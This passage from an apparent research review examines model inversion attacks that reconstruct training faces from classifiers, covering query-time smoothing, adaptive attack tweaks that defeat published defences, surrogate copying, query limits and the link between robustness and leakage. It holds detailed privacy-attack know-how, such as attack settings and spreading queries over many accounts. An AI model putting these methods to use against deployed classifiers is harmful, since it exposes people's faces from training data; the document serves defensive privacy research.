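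The results at σ = 1.0 are better evidence. Going from 1,000 copies to 5,000 lengthened the median interval from 28.37 years to 29.96 and raised accuracy from 81.95% to 84.21%. The released answers did change here, though perhaps mostly because the service refused less often. At a failure rate of 1%, the service needs about 54% of 1,000 votes to certify a label, but only about 52% of 5,000. Fewer refusals raise accuracy directly. They would also lengthen the interval, because the service would answer "high risk" down to slightly lower ages before refusing. If so, the improvement is real, but it comes from removing a drawback of small samples and will shrink as the number of copies grows.

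In the face experiment the service never refused, so refusals can't explain the results. At σ = 0.08, raising N from 10 to 100 increased accuracy from 78.3% to 81.6% and lowered the attack's success rate from 12% to 8%. At σ = 0.10, the same change lowered the success rate from 6% to 4%. These drops are four people and two people out of 100, and either could be due to chance. The team also report that the success rate fell as N rose at other noise scales, which makes a real effect more likely, though probably a small one.

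A small vote may also help the attacker because its result is partly random, and how often each label wins shows how close a picture is to the boundary. Suppose the base classifier gives Alice's label to 60% of the noisy copies of one face and 70% of another's, and Bob's label to the rest. In a vote among ten copies, with ties broken at random, Alice's label wins about 73% of the time for the first face and 90% for the second. An attacker who averages over many similar probes could detect that difference and move towards the second face. With 100 copies, Alice's label wins about 98% of the time for the first face and nearly 100% for the second, so the two look almost the same to the attacker.

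A larger vote makes pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the boundary easier to tell apart. Whether more copies improve privacy therefore depends on which pairs the operator needs to keep indistinguishable.

### The cost of each answer

At N = 100, each query takes 100 times as much computing as it would without smoothing. Running the copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. A camera that checks 1,000 people a day would need 100,000 model runs a day, which is feasible if the model is small. The hundredfold increase would be much harder to handle for a large public service that already runs near capacity.

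Attacks also add to the operator's computing costs. Kahla and colleagues report 10,000 to 16,000 queries per face, so at 100 model runs per query, an attack on one person would require 1 million to 1.6 million runs. A provider that charges by the query could pass on the expense, and higher prices might deter some attackers, but honest customers would pay them too.

The face results suggest that an operator could get most of the protection with a tenth of the computing. At σ = 0.08, accuracy was 3.3 points lower with ten copies than with 100, and attack success was four points higher. But ten copies are nearly useless for certificates, so an operator who also wants to promise each user a certified radius would need hundreds or thousands of copies per query, as in the age experiment. That takes little computing for a small model of medical records but a lot for a large image model.

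## Do the defences hold against an attacker who adapts?

Researchers usually test a defence by running a known attack with its published settings. A real attacker who got poor results would change the settings and try again. When Smith and colleagues did this, most defences that change a model's training lost much of their apparent protection. Jin and colleagues did not run a similar test on query-time smoothing, and one of their experiments suggests how an attacker might get round the smoothing.

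### When a low success rate only means a failed search

A search for Alice's face can fail because the model contains too little information about her, or because the search stalls before finding information that is there. The success rate is low in either case, so it gives only a lower bound on how much the model leaks.

This problem arose earlier in research on adversarial examples. Smith and colleagues recall that defences there repeatedly looked strong because the attacks used to test them could not optimise against them. They cite Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020), whose work encouraged adaptive attacks, which take account of the defence. Such attacks have not become standard in tests of defences against model inversion.

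Some developers tested their defences against adapted attacks. Struppek and colleagues tested negative label smoothing (NegLS) against attacks with other losses, learning rates and starting points. They tried a cross-entropy loss and a higher learning rate separately but not together, so they missed a weakness that the combination exposes. Trap-MID's developers tested it against attackers who knew about its hidden triggers, and MIDRE's developers tested it against an attacker who knew which parts of the images had been blanked out in training.

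### Two changes to a standard attack

Smith and colleagues compared 13 ways of training a face classifier: eight defences, training with no defence, three common techniques that aren't meant for privacy, and AT-AT, which trains a model to be as easy to fool as possible. They used each method with two architectures (ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169) and two face collections (FaceScrub and CelebA), which made 52 models. They attacked each model with the standard Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA) and two modified versions. All the attacks were white-box, and the image generator and the target models stayed the same throughout.

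The modified versions use a different loss. Standard PPA measures progress by distances in a curved space, because ordinary cross-entropy (−log P) goes flat when the target's probability P is close to 1. But defences can cause other problems. Some create dead ends where the search stops while P is still low, and NegLS weakens the gradients directly. The team therefore tried two forms of cross-entropy:

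loss = −Σ qⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the model's probability for class j, and qⱼ is the value the attacker sets for that class. In the ordinary form, q is 1 for Alice and 0 for everyone else. In the other form, which uses the idea behind NegLS, q is about 1.05 for Alice and slightly negative for everyone else.

The slope of this loss with respect to Alice's raw score is her p minus her q. When p is 0.999, the slope is −0.001 in the ordinary form and about −0.051 in the negative form, about fifty times steeper. The negative form keeps a slope of about −0.05 even at p = 1, so the search still has a direction towards Alice. The ordinary form is steepest when p is low, which may help where a defence stalls the search early.

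Besides changing the loss, which alters the direction of the search, the team raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, from 0.005 to 0.05. PPA uses the Adam optimiser, whose step size depends mainly on the learning rate and much less on the size of the gradient. Over the attack's 50 steps, a rate of 0.005 lets each number in the latent vector move by roughly 0.25 at most, and a rate of 0.05 raises that limit tenfold. The larger steps can also carry the search out of a dip in the loss that would trap it at the lower rate.

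The table gives the results for ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub. The last column shows the highest success rate among the three versions of PPA.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Success rate, standard PPA | Success rate, strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
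| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% |
| MixUp | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% |
| AT-AT | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

The undefended model also leaks more under the stronger attack, so its results under that attack are the right baseline for the last column. Against this baseline, the share of otherwise successful attacks that NegLS prevents falls from 87% to 29%. The share falls from 51% to 10% for Trap-MID, and from 82% to 53% for TL-DMI, which trains the early layers only on public images.

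MixUp is a common training technique that blends pairs of images to improve accuracy, not to protect privacy. It looks like a fairly good defence against the standard attack, which has a success rate of 48.8%, but the modified attack reaches 90.6%, close to the rate for the undefended model.

An attacker has no evaluator, so they can't tell which version works best on a given model. They would lose little by using the version with negative label smoothing and the higher learning rate every time. It beat standard PPA on every model in the table except AT-AT, and was always within four points of the best result. Ordinary cross-entropy was less reliable. Its success rate against BiDO was 57.5%, compared with 75.4% for standard PPA.

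The increases don't seem to come from a quirk of the evaluator, since the attack's success rate on NegLS also rose, from 6.9% to 47.6%, when measured with the adversarially trained evaluator. Pictures of the gradients also support the idea that the search failed. During the standard attack on NegLS, the gradients traced the eyes, nose and mouth, although only about one reconstruction in ten succeeded. With Trap-MID the gradients looked much less like a face, yet the modified attack still reached 87.3%, so a developer can't judge whether a model is safe by looking at its gradients.

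### What survived, and where the changes did not help

Only AT-AT held up almost completely. Adapting did not raise the attack's success rate against it on FaceScrub, and raised it from 4.9% to 5.5% on CelebA. But tiny changes to a photograph can fool an AT-AT model, which makes it a poor choice for a door camera, and Smith and colleagues treat AT-AT as an experimental tool.

The other results vary with the data and the architecture. On CelebA with ResNet-152, NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. Trap-MID rose from 9.2% to 30.2%, still less than half the undefended model's 69.5%. MID reached 78.1%, worse than having no defence. On FaceScrub with DenseNet-169, NegLS rose from 20.8% to 83.9% and TL-DMI from 29.4% to 67.4%.

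The team also applied the two changes to IF-GMI, an attack that adjusts the later stages of the image generator as well, but the changes helped against only three of the 13 ResNet-152 models trained on FaceScrub. One of the three was the NegLS model, where the success rate rose from 8.7% to 53.2%. Against the undefended model, even the better of the two modified versions lowered the success rate from 97.6% to 90.8%. The team suggest that other learning rates might work better, since the tenfold increase was arbitrary.

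Standard IF-GMI was already stronger than every version of PPA against some defences, succeeding 93.5% of the time against BiDO and 77.4% against MIDRE. An attacker can run both attacks, so the higher rate is the better guide to the risk. Even that rate is only a lower bound, because someone may develop a better attack.

The study did not cover differentially private training, label-only attacks or smoothing at query time. Its attackers hold the weights, so they can leave out any noise a service adds to queries. Smoothing needs to be tested instead against an adaptive attacker who sees only the smoothed labels and looks for another way to use them.

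### Copying a smoothed model

Jin and colleagues tested one such possibility using model distillation rather than an inversion attack. In distillation, an attacker trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a "teacher", here the service under attack. The team used DisGUIDE, which needs only hard labels from the teacher and no photographs from its training set. DisGUIDE trains more than one student and uses their disagreements to choose which images to send next.

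The teacher classified small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten categories. The team smoothed its answers with the same settings as in their face experiment.

The student still learned the smoothed teacher's overall behaviour. More noise made both the student and the teacher less accurate. Using 10 copies instead of 100 also lowered the teacher's accuracy and tended to lower the student's. Jin and colleagues conclude that at least part of the protection came from making the service worse. In the face experiment, by contrast, light noise had reduced the success of the label-only attack BREP-MI with little effect on accuracy.

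They explain that smoothing hides how the output changes close to one query, while a student model learns from queries spread across the whole input space. Even if the labels stay the same near a photograph of Alice, the label "Alice" still shows which part of the space is hers. They recommend other measures against copying, such as query limits.

### Could an attacker invert the copy?

Copying is hard to treat as a separate threat because a copy can be the first stage of an inversion attack. The attacker could collect smoothed labels for many faces, train a surrogate on them, and then run a white-box attack on the surrogate. LOKT, Nguyen and colleagues' attack, already works this way on unsmoothed services. The attacker can calculate the surrogate's gradients and query it without limit, without interference from the service's noise.

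No published result shows whether this would work. Jin and colleagues tested face reconstruction only with BREP-MI. Nguyen and colleagues attacked the MID and BiDO defences in their main experiments. None of the studies discussed here trains a surrogate on smoothed labels and then inverts it, so the attack is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

Testing only with the BREP-MI attack has made other defences look better than they are. On a CelebA model protected by BiDO, BREP-MI succeeded 37.4% of the time, while another attack, LOKT, succeeded 60.7% of the time. With MID, the figures were 39.2% and 60.3%.

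The diffusion-model attack by Liu and colleagues shows that an attacker may need little local detail. They used a FaceScrub classifier to label about 196,000 public photographs, none of which showed the people it recognised, and trained an image generator on the results. They did not need to probe the classifier around any particular face to build the generator. An average of 56.1% of the selected pictures passed the evaluator, compared with 56.2% for a white-box attack in the same test. The rate rose to 74.8% with a more accurate target model. The attack depends on accurate labels, which smoothing is meant to preserve.

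But smoothing could spoil the surrogate. Public photographs and generated faces are mostly poor matches for anyone the model was trained to recognise, so noise may change their labels much more often than those of clear photographs. If Alice's region shrinks, fewer faces will receive her name. The number of labelled faces per person matters a great deal. The attack by Liu and colleagues did best on people with more than 750 labelled photographs, with a success rate of 68.2%. Nguyen and colleagues found that a surrogate trained directly on labelled public photographs, with few examples of some people, gave a success rate of only 5.9%. The same white-box attack reached 42.1% when LOKT generated the missing examples.

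Stealthy Shield Defense, which gives wrong labels mainly to inputs the model is unsure about, also offers some encouragement, since it stopped nearly all LOKT attacks in one test on CelebA. Smoothing is different because, with enough copies, it gives nearly the same label each time, and a surrogate can learn a consistent label even when it differs from the original model's. Voting over only a few copies would add some randomness near the boundaries, but a network trained on millions of examples can average much of it out.

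The CIFAR-10 result doesn't show which of these possibilities is right. A student can imitate a classifier of ten kinds of object much more easily than a classifier of 1,000 people, and it can score well on ordinary photographs without learning what makes Alice's face distinctive. If robust models do leak more, as Smith and colleagues argue, a faithful copy of a smoothed classifier might be easier to invert than a copy of the original.

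The missing experiment would be fairly simple to set up, since both teams attacked the same kind of model, FaceNet64, trained to recognise 1,000 people from CelebA. But it would need a lot of computing. LOKT used 12.66 million queries on that model, so a service that classifies 100 noisy copies of each query would run the model about 1.27 billion times. Ten copies would cut this to about 127 million runs and still give a useful first answer.

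### Wider probes and larger query budgets

An attacker could also adapt BREP-MI, which Jin and colleagues ran with settings meant for undefended models. The attack already adapts a little, since it widens its sphere whenever the model gives all 32 probes around a face the target's label.

The attacker might do better by starting with a larger radius. For a deep model, Kahla and colleagues' bound on the error in the estimated direction has one term proportional to 1/R² and another proportional to L²R², where R is the radius and L measures how nonlinear the model is. The best radius therefore grows as L falls, and halving L would increase it by about 40% if everything else stayed the same. If smoothing makes the labels vary more simply from one face to another, wider probes could recover some of the lost information about direction. The published tests don't show how large this effect is, because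 the noise acts on pixels and the probes move through the generator's latent space.

More probes at each radius could help too. Suppose only 1% of the directions around a face lead out of Alice's region. With 32 probes, the attacker has a 72% chance of missing all of them, but with 320 the chance is 4%. Kahla and colleagues found that extra probes improved their attack when the query budget was large. With a small budget, spending the queries on more rounds worked slightly better.

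A larger query budget can also make a copy of the model more useful to an attacker than its accuracy suggests. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 experiment in which raising the budget from 10,000 to 200,000 queries improved the copy's accuracy only from 84.2% to 87.8%. But the share of adversarial examples made with the copy that also fooled the target rose from 68.8% to 99.3%. The experiment did not involve inversion or smoothing, but it suggests that a copy's accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much an attacker has gained.

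### Query limits and detection

The operator can respond by limiting queries. Kahla and colleagues note that Google's Cloud Vision service restricts the number of queries per minute, and that other providers may ban users who send unusually many. How much this helps depends on the attack. Suppose a service allows each account 1,000 queries a day:

| Attack | Queries | Time with one account |
|---|---|---|
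| BREP-MI, one person | 10,000–16,000 | 10–16 days |
| Diffusion model, all 530 people | about 196,000, plus those for selecting pictures | over 6 months |
| LOKT, all 1,000 people | 12.66 million | nearly 35 years |

The limit would make LOKT impractical for a single account, but would only delay an attacker who wants one face and uses BREP-MI. An attacker with many accounts can divide the work. This is particularly easy for the diffusion-model attack, because the choice of training photographs doesn't depend on earlier answers. With 100 accounts, the attacker could have all the photographs labelled in two days.

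Monitoring queries for signs of an attack may work better against BREP-MI than against the diffusion-model attack. BREP-MI sends groups of closely related faces, which a provider could look for. The diffusion-model attack starts with ordinary photographs of thousands of different people, each sent once, and these may look much like a public service's normal traffic. They would stand out more at a company's door camera, where nearly every visitor should be an employee. None of the studies discussed here measures how often such monitoring would catch an attacker or how many honest users it would block.

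### If the weights get out

All of these measures depend on keeping the model on a server the operator controls. Smoothing at query time gives no protection once an attacker has the weights, because the attacker can run the classifier without the noise. Jin and colleagues smoothed an ordinary FaceNet64 without retraining it, so a stolen copy would be undefended.

As Kahla and colleagues point out, such an attacker can also work offline with unlimited queries, so usage limits and monitoring no longer help. A company takes this risk if it stores the model in each door camera, because someone who steals a camera may be able to copy the weights. Only a defence built into training would then remain. In the FaceScrub tests on ResNet-152, the modified attack succeeded at least 45% of the time against every such defence that Smith and colleagues consider practical.

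## Is lower dependence on the input what keeps training data private?

Lower dependence on the input is probably not what keeps training data private, at least against an attacker who has the model's weights. MID and BiDO penalise this dependence, on the theory that attackers exploit the surplus detail a model retains from its inputs. In 2026 Torp and colleagues tested this theory in three ways, and it did badly each time. They argue instead that a model exposes faces when it recognises people by features humans can see, and exposes much less when it relies on patterns too faint for anyone to notice.

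Torp and colleagues associate more leakage with a model whose answers are stable under small changes. If they are right, smoothing becomes harder to understand, because it increases that kind of stability.

### Three tests of the dependence theory

The team first measured HSIC, the dependence score that BiDO tries to lower, between the training photographs and the outputs of four successive blocks of layers. The table gives the scores for the first and last blocks of ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub, along with the success rate of the Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA).

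| Defence | PPA success rate | HSIC, first block | HSIC, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 71.66 | 72.72 |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 71.73 | 72.58 |
| Negative label smoothing | 16.0% | 71.64 | 73.63 |
| BiDO, usual settings | 78.0% | 73.68 | 73.63 |
| BiDO, retuned | 81.5% | 2.16 | 71.81 |

The two defences that stopped most attacks left HSIC almost unchanged, and BiDO slightly raised it. On the smaller ResNet-18, BiDO nearly doubled HSIC at the third block, from 37.80 to 73.80, while attack success fell from 90.1% to 53.0%.

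To see what a real cut in HSIC would do, the team retuned BiDO. They dropped its reward for depending on the labels and made its penalty on the inputs 50 times weaker, since a strong penalty alone stops the network from learning. HSIC at the first block fell to 2.16, but PPA still succeeded 81.5% of the time. The rise from 78.0% with the original BiDO means little, because the team attacked only 75 people in the retuned network and the two versions differ in both terms. The undefended network is a better comparison, and relative to it, the large cut in HSIC lowered attack success by only about 7 points.

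For the second test, the team shuffled the names on the training photographs, so that each name covered a random mixture of people. A network can learn such labels only by memorising the photographs one by one. The ResNet-152 memorised them almost perfectly, scoring 99.6% on the photographs it had seen and 0.1% on new ones. PPA's reconstructions were far from every photograph filed under the target name, with an average FaceNet distance of 1.249 to the closest one, compared with 0.768 for a network trained on the true names. This is evidence against the idea that memorisation causes leakage, because PPA should then have done very well on the shuffled names.

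In the third test, the team trained a new network on photographs with 97.8% of the pixels deleted. To choose which pixels to keep, they first put an extra layer in front of another network to multiply each pixel by an adjustable weight, and penalised those weights until nearly all of them reached zero. They then discarded that network and kept the roughly 1,100 pixel positions whose weights had not reached zero.

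The new network was 91.0% accurate, and PPA succeeded against it 59.2% of the time. The team also trained an undefended network on whole photographs, stopping early to keep its accuracy down to 91.7%. PPA succeeded against that network 63.4% of the time. IF-GMI, a stronger attack, succeeded 86.0% of the time against the new network and 88.6% against the undefended one. Deleting nearly all the pixels therefore gave almost no protection beyond what the loss of accuracy would explain.

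The deleted pixels had no effect on the model, so they would have counted as perfectly safe under the guarantees that cover only unbiased attackers, but PPA's generator still filled them in.

### How far the tests reach

HSIC is a poor measure of information. In the retuned BiDO network it is 1.26 at the second block and 71.81 at the fourth. The fourth block's output is computed from the second's, so it can't contain more information about the photograph than the second's does. A network can evidently lower its HSIC at one layer by storing information in a form that HSIC doesn't detect. The scores also provide little evidence about MID, which adds its random layer after the fourth block.

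The test with shuffled names shows that memorising photographs doesn't help an attacker who wants a class representative. PPA looks for an image that the model classifies as "Alice Moreau", but the photographs under that name now show a random mixture of people with no common face. The network may still have stored each photograph in a form that another attack could use. For example, membership inference might work very well on a model that correctly classifies 99.6% of its training photographs and almost no others.

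Deleting 97.8% of the pixels removes less than 97.8% of the information, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. The remaining 1,100 pixels are about as many as in a 33-by-33 thumbnail, which can be enough to recognise someone. Torp and colleagues' method also kept the pixel positions most useful for telling people apart. They acknowledge that dependence is minimal here only "in at least one intuitive view".

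Reducing a model's dependence on its input also doesn't guarantee that its weights reveal less about the training data. In these defences, HSIC and mutual information measure how much a layer or an answer reveals about the photograph passing through the model, but an attacker with the weights wants to know what the model learned about Alice during training. A door camera could ignore the lighting, the background and the angle of her head in every query, and its weights would still have to contain a way of recognising her.

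Differentially private training limits the second kind, but none of the three tests used it, so they don't count against its guarantee.

### Features that people can see, and features they can't

The alternative explanation comes from research on adversarial examples, in which Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that classifiers learn two kinds of useful feature. Robust features, such as the shape of a jaw, still indicate the right class after small changes to the picture. Non-robust features also help to classify new photographs, but they are so faint that a tiny change can erase or imitate them. For example, photographs of Alice might share a slight ripple in brightness that no person would notice.

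Torp and colleagues apply this to inversion, where an attacker searches for a picture that the model scores highly as Alice. If the model recognises her by her jaw and eyes, the search will tend to find a face with those features, but if it relies on the ripple, the search may produce a stranger's face with the right ripple.

Nobody can directly observe which features a model uses, so the team measured robust accuracy, the share of photographs that a model still classifies correctly after an adversary alters them. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and limited how much it could change each pixel value. The usual limit, about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, reduced nearly every model's robust accuracy to zero, so they used much smaller limits of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1, all below a single step.

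The table shows results for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub, at a limit of 0.0005, about an eighth of a step. AT-AT, the team's method, trains a model to rely on non-robust features.

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | PPA success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 84.7% | 78.0% |
| MID | 95.0% | 77.0% | 39.1% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
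| Negative label smoothing | 90.6% | 76.9% | 16.0% |
| AT-AT | 93.9% | 0.0% | 5.8% |

In the first four rows, leakage falls as robust accuracy falls. The team fitted a regression to 18 models, covering no defence, MID, BiDO and TL-DMI on two networks and two face collections:

attack success = b₀ + b₁·(ordinary accuracy) + b₂·(robust accuracy at 0.0025) + b₃·(robust accuracy at 0.0005) + b₄·(robust accuracy at 0.00001)

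R², the share of the variation that a regression accounts for, was 0.93 for this linear version and 0.95 for one designed for percentages. The predictions were off by four or five points on average. Once the regression included robust accuracy, ordinary accuracy added almost nothing.

However, with five fitted numbers, it is fairly easy to match 18 points, and these points come from only a few training methods. When the team measured leakage with IF-GMI, R² fell to 0.63 for the linear version and 0.84 for the other. Robust accuracy is also an indirect measure of which features a model uses. *Discussion and Author Responses*, an exchange about the 2019 theory, notes that models can also be easy to fool because of "bugs", such as overfitting to a limited sample, which need not involve useful features.

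### Training a model to be easy to fool

A correlation can't show that non-robust features protect privacy, so Torp and colleagues tried to produce these features deliberately with anti-adversarial training (AT-AT), which reverses adversarial training. Both methods start by finding a tiny change that makes the current model mistake a photograph of Alice for one of Bob. Adversarial training then teaches the model to call the altered photograph "Alice", while AT-AT teaches it to answer "Bob", although a person would still see Alice. The model can learn that answer only from the tiny change. A second term in the loss rewards correct names on unaltered photographs, and a weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

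The team trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub and chose five at random to receive the extra term. PPA succeeded against 84% of targets in the networks without the term and 6.5% in those with it (AT-AT). Because the assignment was random, the extra term almost certainly caused the difference.

The defence also made the main AT-AT model extremely fragile. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.00001, about a 400th of the step between adjacent brightness levels, cut its accuracy to 11.9%, while an undefended network stayed at 96.0%. An intruder who could feed altered pictures to a door camera using such a model might easily pass as an employee.

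The randomised test shows that the AT-AT term reduces leakage, but not why. The term might also have made the attacker's search harder, as some other defences do. Smith and colleagues' adapted attacks recovered almost nothing more from AT-AT models, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Does the pattern hold for other defences?

Torp and colleagues expected their regression to fail for defences that mainly disrupt the attacker's search, such as negative label smoothing. In October 2026, Smith and colleagues argued that these exceptions came mostly from weak attacks. Under an adapted attack, leakage from models trained with negative label smoothing was much closer to the level expected from their robust accuracy.

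The October study first applied the published coefficients to 32 models not used in the original regression. The fit was poor, with a pseudo-R² (a counterpart of R² for outcomes that are percentages) of 0.317. The study then fitted new coefficients to 16 models that had either no defence or one of MID, BiDO and TL-DMI, and tested them on the same 32 models, which covered five other defences, MixUp and two strengths of adversarial training. The table gives the pseudo-R² on those 32 models.

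| Attack | Standard evaluator | Adversarially trained evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPA | 0.598 | 0.701 |
| Strongest of three versions of PPA | 0.655 | 0.740 |

The typical prediction error fell from 28 points in the top left cell to 16 in the bottom right. This drop is good evidence of a broad association, but the predictions are still far too imprecise to replace an attack on the particular model a company wants to release.

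The individual coefficients are less trustworthy. In the original regression, higher robust accuracy at the smallest change was associated with more leakage, but in all four October regressions it was associated with less. Torp and colleagues had used their coefficients to estimate how much robust accuracy is traded for privacy, such as 0.91 points at that size of change for each point of attack success. The change of sign suggests that developers shouldn't rely on such estimates.

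Trap-MID, which trains a model to respond to hidden triggers, is a clear exception. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, its robust accuracy was 0% at a limit of 0.0005 and 85.6% at 0.00001, almost the same as TL-DMI's 0% and 83.6%. Yet the strongest version of PPA reached 87.3% against Trap-MID and only 45.9% against TL-DMI. This is probably because a model can respond to invisible triggers and still contain information about what Alice's face looks like. Low robust accuracy shows that faint patterns can override the visible features, but an attacker may still be able to recover those features.

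To explain the general pattern, Smith and colleagues suggest that the gradients of robust models may point more towards other realistic faces, which are the only images an attacker's generator can produce. They scored how closely each model's gradients pointed towards such faces, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.42 for a mildly adversarially trained network, 0.14 for an undefended one and 0.02 for AT-AT. Across all the held-out models, however, the score predicted leakage very weakly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.085.

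### Do robust models leak more than ordinary ones?

AT-AT models leak very little by every measure. The evidence on adversarially trained models is weaker, because whether they appear to leak more than undefended ones still depends on which evaluator is used to score the reconstructed faces.

FaceNet distances don't settle the question either. With standard PPA, faces reconstructed from the mildly adversarially trained FaceScrub network were closer to the real photographs than those from the undefended network (0.758 against 0.806), but with the strongest attack, the undefended network's faces were closer (0.712 against 0.758).

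Some earlier work does suggest more leakage. Torp and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Mejia and colleagues in which adversarial training allowed low-resolution inversion attacks that had previously failed to succeed. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion* (2021) found something similar for attackers trying to recover the queried picture. Its inverse model used logits, the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities, and produced significantly better reconstructions when the classifier was robust.

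Nearly all of this evidence comes from photographs of celebrities. Torp and colleagues also tested pictures of dog breeds, but not medical records or text. In their main experiments and in the October study, every attacker had the model's weights.

### Why smoothing seems to point the other way

Jin and colleagues found that smoothing a face classifier's answers made the label-only attack BREP-MI much less successful. Smoothing also made the answers more robust, which seems at first to conflict with the studies by Torp's and Smith's teams that link greater robustness with more leakage.

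Smoothing probably affects BREP-MI and PPA differently because the attackers have different access. It hides some of the label changes that BREP-MI needs, while PPA works from the model's weights and never uses the service's outputs.

The source of the robustness also differs. Adversarial training changes the weights, so the model itself relies more on visible features. In the smoothing experiment, the robustness came only from the vote, so a stolen copy of the classifier would reveal exactly as much about the training data as it would have without smoothing.

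Averaging over altered copies can hide a signal from an attacker who sees only the final label. It can also strengthen that signal for an attacker who has the weights and can calculate the gradients, as it does in the white-box attack AlignMI.

This explanation fits the published results, but nobody has tested it by running both kinds of attack on the same smoothed model. The two kinds of access might also be less distinct if an attacker copies the service, because the copy could pick up the more robust behaviour. Torp and colleagues cite work by Khaled and colleagues (2022) in which extraction attacks were often more effective on adversarially trained models.

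### The possible cost of retraining on noisy images

The explanation matters to companies that want to recover the accuracy they lose to smoothing, because the usual remedy, retraining the model on noisy images, does change the weights.

Noise makes faint patterns less useful to a model. If a pattern shifts every value in a 64-by-64 colour picture by 0.0005, an ideal detector that knows the original picture can always tell whether the pattern is there when there is no noise. With noise at σ = 0.05 it is right only 71% of the time, and at σ = 0.10 only 61%. Training on noisy pictures therefore encourages a model to rely more on jaws and eyes, which might make it leak more to someone who steals the weights, even though the noise would have improved the company's service for its users.

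A company might instead try to protect its weights with AT-AT and its answers with smoothing, but the noise would probably ruin the AT-AT model's accuracy. Square, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, finds harmful changes by random search, without gradients. With changes of at most 0.0025 per value, it cut an AT-AT model's accuracy to 10.1%, compared with 89.4% for an undefended model. Smoothing at σ = 0.05 adds noise about 20 times larger. Random noise is less harmful than chosen changes of the same size, so only a direct test could show how much the noise would affect the vote.

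### An experiment that would decide it

A research team could borrow the randomised design that Torp and colleagues used for AT-AT. They would train ten face classifiers on the same photographs, adding noise to the images for five classifiers chosen at random. They would then run inversion attacks on every model through the weights, through plain labels, and through smoothed labels, targeting the same people each time.

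The attacks on the weights would show whether noisy training makes a stolen model reveal more about its training data. The plain labels would show how the new weights alone affect a label-only attack, and the smoothed labels would add the effect of the vote. The team should use both BREP-MI and the copying attack LOKT for the label-only attacks, since smoothing may affect them very differently.

Both kinds of attack would have to work on the chosen model. PPA and IF-GMI target high-resolution pictures, while researchers have tested label-only attacks mainly at low resolution. The simplest choice might be to use the low-resolution FaceNet64 classifier from the smoothing experiment with an older white-box attack such as KED-MI.

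The comparison would also need some ordinary models whose training stopped early, because noisy training may lower accuracy on clear photographs, and less accurate models tend to leak less. People should judge a sample of the reconstructions, since the two kinds of evaluator disagree most about robust models.

If training on noisy images made attacks on the weights more successful, a company that keeps its classifier inside door cameras would have good reason to avoid it, while one that keeps the model on a well-guarded server might accept the risk. If it made no difference to these attacks, both companies could retrain on noisy images to recover some of the accuracy they lose through smoothing.
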